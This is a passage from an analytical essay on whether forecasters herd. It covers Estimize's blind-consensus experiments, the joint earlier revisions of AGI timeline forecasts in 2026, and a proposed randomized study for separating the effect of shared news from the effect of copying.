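The margins were small, partly because both averages include the same forecasts from users who didn't revise. In five of its ten wins, the blind consensus was more accurate by about a tenth of a cent or less. For Gilead, a drug company, it was less accurate by 2.9 cents. Over all 13 companies, the average error was 22.9 cents with either method. The pilot therefore shows that the blind consensus won more often, but not that it reduced the average error. Da and Huang tested each win by leaving out one forecaster at a time. This checks whether the result depends on a single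 person, but not whether it would recur in another quarter.

Because of the experiments' results, Estimize began in November 2015 to hide other forecasts from users until they had made their own. For the same 1,641 companies, its consensus beat the Wall Street consensus 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time after the change. This comparison isn't randomised, so other changes could have contributed, such as users gaining experience.

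### From quarterly profits to rarer events

The experiments show that people move towards other forecasts when they can see them, but not that copying caused any particular joint revision, on Estimize or elsewhere. If forecasts fell together after a company's profit warning, a researcher would need forecasts made after the same warning by people who couldn't see anyone else's to estimate how much seeing other forecasts had added to the fall.

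Companies also report profits every quarter, so Da and Huang could compare the two kinds of consensus with 103 outcomes within months. For a one-time event that may be decades away, comparison with a blind group could quickly show whether seeing other forecasts reduces disagreement, but it could take decades to learn which consensus was more accurate.

A consensus of blind forecasts can be less accurate than one formed when forecasters see each other's forecasts. Suppose one forecaster typically misses by 1 year and nine others by 10 years, and their errors are unrelated. The average of their blind forecasts will typically miss by 3 years. If the nine recognise the expert and copy her, the consensus will typically miss by only 1 year. But people may not know whom to copy. Da and Huang measured influence by how often users viewed one another's forecasts, and found that a user's accuracy made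 no difference to their influence.

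## What can be learned from joint revisions of AGI forecasts

In early 2026, several prominent AGI forecasters moved their dates earlier within a few months of one another. Nobody ran an experiment that hid some of the forecasts, so the evidence consists of the dates, the news before each revision and the reasons the forecasters gave.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) plots how 13 named people, FutureSearch itself and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, changed their forecasts from 2023 onwards. They were forecasting roughly the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. During 2025, several, including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, moved to later dates, and only one person moved to an earlier date. But everybody who revised between January and April 2026 moved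 to an earlier date.

If eight people revised for unrelated reasons, and each was equally likely to move either way, all eight would move the same direction less than 1% of the time. Coincidence is therefore unlikely, but shared news and copying would both produce this pattern. We can't tell from the chart who moved first, because FutureSearch rounds the forecasts to four dates and plots some revisions from January 2026 as late 2025. Counting only people who revised also leaves out anyone who read the same news and kept their old date.

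### The news before each forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people on the chart, work together at the AI Futures Project, a research group. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gives their new dates for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had published the model behind their forecasts on 31 December 2025.

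Much of the news the forecasters cite comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and a system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time.

| When | Public evidence | Who could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | METR's revised measurements, which showed a faster trend | All the forecasters below |
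| Early February | Annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Kokotajlo and Lifland, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Metaculus users |
| By April | METR's results for three new systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | The same |
| 8 May | METR's result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes | Late respondents on the institute's panel, Metaculus users |

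Forecasters working alone therefore had good reasons to revise in the same direction.

The last result came out while the Forecasting Research Institute was surveying a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, and METR's new result had nearly reached that by 8 May.

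If the institute recorded when each answer arrived, it could compare answers from before and after 8 May. Panellists had little time to learn how others had responded, so a difference would mostly reflect the result. But people who answer in the last three days of a survey may differ from those who answer promptly.

### Did Metaculus move the other way?

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users to forecast when AGI would arrive. The table combines the figures from late October 2025 with those on Metaculus on 20 June 2026 and in October 2026. The quartiles are the dates by which users collectively saw a 25% and a 75% chance of AGI.

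| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

Between October 2025 and June 2026, the Metaculus median moved four months earlier, while the lower quartile moved five months later and the upper quartile four years earlier. In February, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* put the median at 2033, which doesn't suggest a large swing in between. Metaculus users therefore saw a slightly lower chance of AGI in the next few years and a greater chance of it by the early 2040s, but overall they didn't move in the opposite direction to the named forecasters.

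The passage of time can explain part of the move to later dates. If a forecaster sees a 10% chance of AGI in each coming year, her median date is always about 6.6 years away. After eight months without AGI, that date is eight months later, though she has learned only that AGI hasn't arrived.

The Metaculus median then fell by 27 months between June and October 2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland had made their large revision in April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in August that their dates had become only slightly earlier. This timing doesn't necessarily mean that Metaculus users followed them. Other news came out over the summer, and the way Metaculus combines forecasts can also cause a delay. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) describes the community forecast as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

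Suppose every user forecasts 2033 and would move to 2031 on reading the news in April, but many don't return to the website for months. The median stays at 2033 until the new forecasts carry more than half the weight, and then jumps to 2031. The jump comes late, even though every user responded independently to the April news.

Different definitions also make it risky to compare the two groups. The Metaculus question requires a system that can pass a demanding conversation test and perform robotic tasks such as assembling a car from instructions, whereas an automated coder needs neither ability, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. If a forecaster expects AI to master programming in 2029 and robotics in 2033, she expects a system that can do both in 2033. If good news about programming moves her programming date to 2028, her date for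 the combined system is still 2033.

### A panel that answered twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates than Kokotajlo and Lifland. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. But the panellists were estimating when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, assuming this happened before 2100. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 might therefore answer 2040 if she thinks her colleagues will be slow to accept it.

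The median expert also gave only an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't report any AGI dates the panel gave earlier, so we can't tell from the survey whether panellists had changed their dates.

The survey did repeat a question from summer 2025 about how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The table gives the averages for people who answered both times.

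| | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters started lower and moved further, as we would expect if both groups were responding to the same news. The earlier model, in which forecasters update alone, reproduces both groups' revisions if the news points to level 8.24 and has a weight of 0.53. This is weak evidence, because two adjustable numbers can fit many pairs of revisions. Applying the same numbers to the public is a harder test. With those numbers, the public's average would have risen by 0.56, but it rose by 0.07. The public may not have followed the news, or may have given it much less weight.

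The superforecasters could also have looked up the experts' earlier forecasts, which the institute had published. But adopting the experts' old average would have brought them only to 7.86, so copying it can't explain the whole revision.

The forecasters also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% (about 40 people) raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than one.

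### The reasons forecasters gave

Kokotajlo and Lifland explained their April revision in enough detail for readers to check whether their reasons account for its size. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he considered necessary for an automated coder from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

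The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours at the start of the institute's survey. If a year is 2,000 working hours, a horizon of three years is 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months at the old speed. A horizon of one year is 10.4 doublings away, which takes 42 months at the new speed. This simple calculation moves the date about two years earlier, while Kokotajlo's median moved about a year and a half. The AI Futures model is more complicated, but his stated reasons could easily explain the revision without copying.

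But this doesn't prove that they caused it. Forecasters choose the inputs to their models, and a colleague's enthusiasm for a new system can make it seem more impressive. Kokotajlo and Lifland also work together and use the same model and data, so their revisions aren't independent.

One of their reasons does involve other people's forecasts. Researchers at AI companies, including some whom Kokotajlo and Lifland respect, kept predicting that AI would soon automate AI research. AI Futures Project gave these predictions some weight, but not much. If nobody at these companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be good reason to doubt one would arrive by then.

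This is influence, and it seems sensible. But a timing test that looks for one revision followed by another would not detect it, because the company researchers were repeating old predictions.

In the comments on the forum version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader inferred that the forecasts depended heavily on how impressive new systems were and slightly on opinions inside AI companies, and the authors agreed. FutureSearch describes a less direct influence. Its author treats a hunch about how he or others will soon revise as a reason to revise now. If he acts on a hunch about others and it is correct, he will seem to have led them.

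Written reasons would be more useful if researchers had them from many people. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of explanations from the institute's panellists in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Researchers could use such explanations to check whether panellists who mention a particular forecaster later move towards that person's date. This method would still miss panellists who were influenced without noticing or who preferred not to mention it.

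### Who relies on whom

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people often discuss AI timelines, answered a survey about whose views on AGI dates they relied on most. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published AGI forecasts. Kokotajlo was in the next group, so he already influenced other people's dates more than three years before his April 2026 revision.

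The survey doesn't show how much influence he had. Anybody could take part, and respondents ranked the people they relied on but didn't say how much weight they gave each. Some may have exaggerated their independence because having one's own view carries prestige. Others may have relied on people who in turn relied on Cotra or Kokotajlo.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raises the same concern, suggesting that people may treat one another's dates as independent when all of them come from perhaps ten people. If 1,000 forecasters copied ten independent people in equal numbers, their average would contain no more information than the average of those ten.

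Forecasters can influence one another only if they know one another's forecasts, and AGI forecasters can usually find these out. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* placed his own dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After more careful thought, he decided he was closer to Lifland and said his views weren't very stable.

Metaculus users see the community forecast when they visit a question. In *Why do Metaculus and Manifold display the community*, an online discussion, one user wished the website would hide it by default so it wouldn't anchor their own forecast. Another replied that experienced users could switch it off. The AGI question's page also displays recent news articles, so a user who opens it may see new public evidence and the community forecast within seconds of each other.

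*How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* found little evidence of herding on Metaculus, or at least no sign that it increased as more people forecast. But users tended to choose the median even when it wasn't a multiple of five, and so not a number that is popular anyway. If many people answer exactly 37% when the median is 37%, shared news might explain why they are close to that number, but copying better explains the exact match.

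A popular number is also likely to become the median, so forecasts may match the median without being copied from it. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare each forecast with the median displayed just before the user made it.

### Named and anonymous forecasters

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish under their own names, while Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute report group medians, so reputation could affect Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts more. They did make the larger revision in spring 2026, but this is weak evidence of reputation's effect because other differences could also explain it. They had studied the programming results closely, were forecasting an event that depended directly on programming, and planned to publish an update every quarter.

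A reputational motive could also work in either direction, as it did for company analysts. A forecaster known for early dates might fear looking out of touch if she moves later, or might gain attention by moving earlier than others. To isolate the motive, researchers would need to ask similar people the same question on the same day, with only some expecting their names to be published.

### When forecasters ask the same AI systems

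Forecasters may also agree because they ask the same AI system. Two people who ask it what METR's latest results imply may get almost the same answer. Each may think of that answer as private research, but it is closer to a public signal. If the system bases its answer on dates that prominent forecasters have published, those forecasters also influence people who have never read them.

Spiro studied this possibility with 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were known. He asked three AI systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the probability of each event. Each system's error was its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two systems' errors was 0.77. By the earlier formula for correlated forecasters, an average of the three systems counts as only 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro concluded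 that they were in effect a single oracle with some noise.

But errors of this kind can be highly correlated even if the systems share no weakness. Suppose half of the events happen, and each system has its own signal that is right three times in four, whatever the other signals show. Each system honestly reports a probability of 75% or 25%. Every system's probability is then too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, by either 0.25 or 0.75.

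The correlation between two systems' errors is then 0.75, almost the same as Spiro's figure. Their average squared error is 0.19, while the real systems scored between 0.16 and 0.18. Consulting all three would still be well worthwhile, because if all three forecast 75%, their combined evidence would give odds of 27 to 1.

The real systems probably share some errors. They learned from much of the same text, and all three gave "yes" too high a probability on average. But the correlation of 0.77 doesn't show how large the shared errors are. A better measure would compare the systems' probabilities separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

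Spiro also tested whether AI systems had influenced Metaculus users after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. For 179 questions, he compared the community's forecast just before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The community moved towards the AI systems' forecasts, but also towards the eventual outcomes. Once he allowed for the outcomes, a 50-point gap between an AI forecast and the community's old forecast was associated with a shift of only about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

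This is weak evidence that AI systems had no influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and a shift of almost 4 points would also fit the data. Spiro collected the AI forecasts in 2025, so Metaculus users in early 2023 couldn't have seen them. ChatGPT had been available to those users for about two months, compared with more than three years for forecasters in 2026.

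### Which tests work for AGI forecasts

Of the tests that researchers have used on analysts and economists, some need an outcome and others don't.

| Test | AGI dates | Resolved benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|
| S, or another error test | Not possible yet | Possible |
| Whether forecasters return to the consensus | Possible, but noise looks like herding | Same problem |
| How much of a gap a forecaster closes | Possible with exact dates, but weak just after major news | Same problem |
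| Whether stated uncertainty fits honest forecasting | Possible, but only under a model | Outcomes can help to check the model |
| Hiding other forecasts from a random group | Possible, but can't yet show who is more accurate | Possible, including accuracy |

Researchers can't calculate S for AGI dates yet, but they can for questions about test scores or company revenue. By October 2026, for example, 755 Metaculus users had forecast the highest score an AI system would achieve before 2027 on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2. In January, AI Futures Project invited people to forecast benchmark scores and revenues for the year.

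Large surprises limit what S can show for these questions, because they move it towards 0.5 and can hide a bias. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. One powerful new system can also beat the forecasts for twenty benchmarks at once, and those twenty results provide much less evidence than twenty separate surprises would.

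Even a good estimate of S might not carry over to AGI forecasts. A forecaster who knows she will be scored within a year may report honestly, but may shade a forecast that nobody can check for decades.

The revision test checks whether people return to the consensus. It can be used before the outcome is known, but noise can look like herding. Noise can easily enter AGI forecasts, as it did with the commenter who changed his mind on closer examination.

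Tests for influence based on the timing of revisions are weakest just after a major result, when many people revise at once. They would work better in a month with little news, when one forecaster changes her date for a reason that applies only to her. Suppose she corrects a mistake in her spreadsheet and moves her date from 2032 to 2029. If people who had relied on her date then move theirs earlier, without any other news, that is good evidence that she influenced them.

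Full probability distributions can provide evidence immediately. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the total variation in the panel's forecasts. In the earlier model of honest forecasters, the variance between forecasters divided by their stated variance equals the weight they give their private signals. Roughly equal contributions put this ratio near 1, which would mean that the experts gave public evidence almost no weight.

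That is hard to believe of experts who read the same research. The conforming group in the earlier example had a ratio below one quarter, so the panel doesn't seem to have a strong wish to conform. But overconfidence, noise or different starting beliefs would raise the ratio and could hide some conformity. Murphy and colleagues also combined many questions, and the ratio for AGI dates alone could be different.

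### A study for the next major result

Researchers could learn much more from the next major AI result if they prepared for it. They have already run panels of roughly the right size. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months, and the institute now surveys its AI panel every month.

A study with 400 people could work like this:

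1. Every month, participants give a probability distribution for the date of AGI under one fixed definition. They also forecast about a dozen benchmark scores that will be known within a year.
2. The researchers decide in advance what counts as a major result, such as a METR time horizon twice as long as the previous record. When one appears, they send everybody the same report.
3. Participants revise without seeing the panel's forecasts. They also say which other forecasts they have seen and which AI systems they have consulted.
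4. A random half sees the median of these blind revisions. The other half reads the report again. Everybody can then revise once more.

The second group, which doesn't see the median, shows how much forecasters revise without it. Suppose its members close 10% of the gap between their blind forecasts and the median, while those who see the median close 35%. The best estimate is then that seeing the median accounts for 25 of the 35 percentage points.

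The researchers should compare the spread of the forecasts as well as the average date. With 200 people in each half, they could reliably detect a shift of about seven months in the average caused by seeing the median, if individual forecasts typically change by two years in the last step.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Blind forecasts move a lot in one direction, and seeing the median adds little | The news can produce a joint revision without the panel's consensus |
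| Blind forecasts move a lot, then bunch around the median when people see it | The news explains most of the shift, and influence explains the extra agreement |
| Blind forecasts hardly move, but bunch around the median when people see it | Forecasters influence one another, but neither this result nor the panel's consensus explains a large shift in one direction |
| Forecasts hardly change at either step | The result was unimportant to the forecasters, or they held their views firmly |

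In the third case, a few prominent forecasters might still lead others to revise together in public. The researchers couldn't detect this using the panel's median if it had hardly moved, so they could also show another randomly chosen group the revised date of a forecaster whom many participants say they rely on. If that group moved towards her date and the others didn't, her forecast would be the likely cause.

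The researchers could test for reputational motives by telling a random half of each group that their final forecasts will be published under their names. If these people move further towards the median than the anonymous ones, concern for reputation is a likely reason. If they move away from it, they may be trying to stand out. The researchers could also ask a random half not to use AI systems, and check whether their blind forecasts are less alike than those of the other half.

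The hardest part would be keeping participants from reading other people's opinions before they make their blind forecasts. News of a major AI result spreads within hours, along with opinions that could influence the blind revisions. METR or an AI company could prevent much of this by giving the panel a result in confidence a day before publication.

The benchmark questions would show within a year whether seeing the median made forecasts more accurate, and S could show whether either group had biased its forecasts towards or away from the consensus. But one major result is only one common information shock, however many people take part, so the researchers would need to repeat the study after several results to learn how much of a typical joint revision comes from the news.
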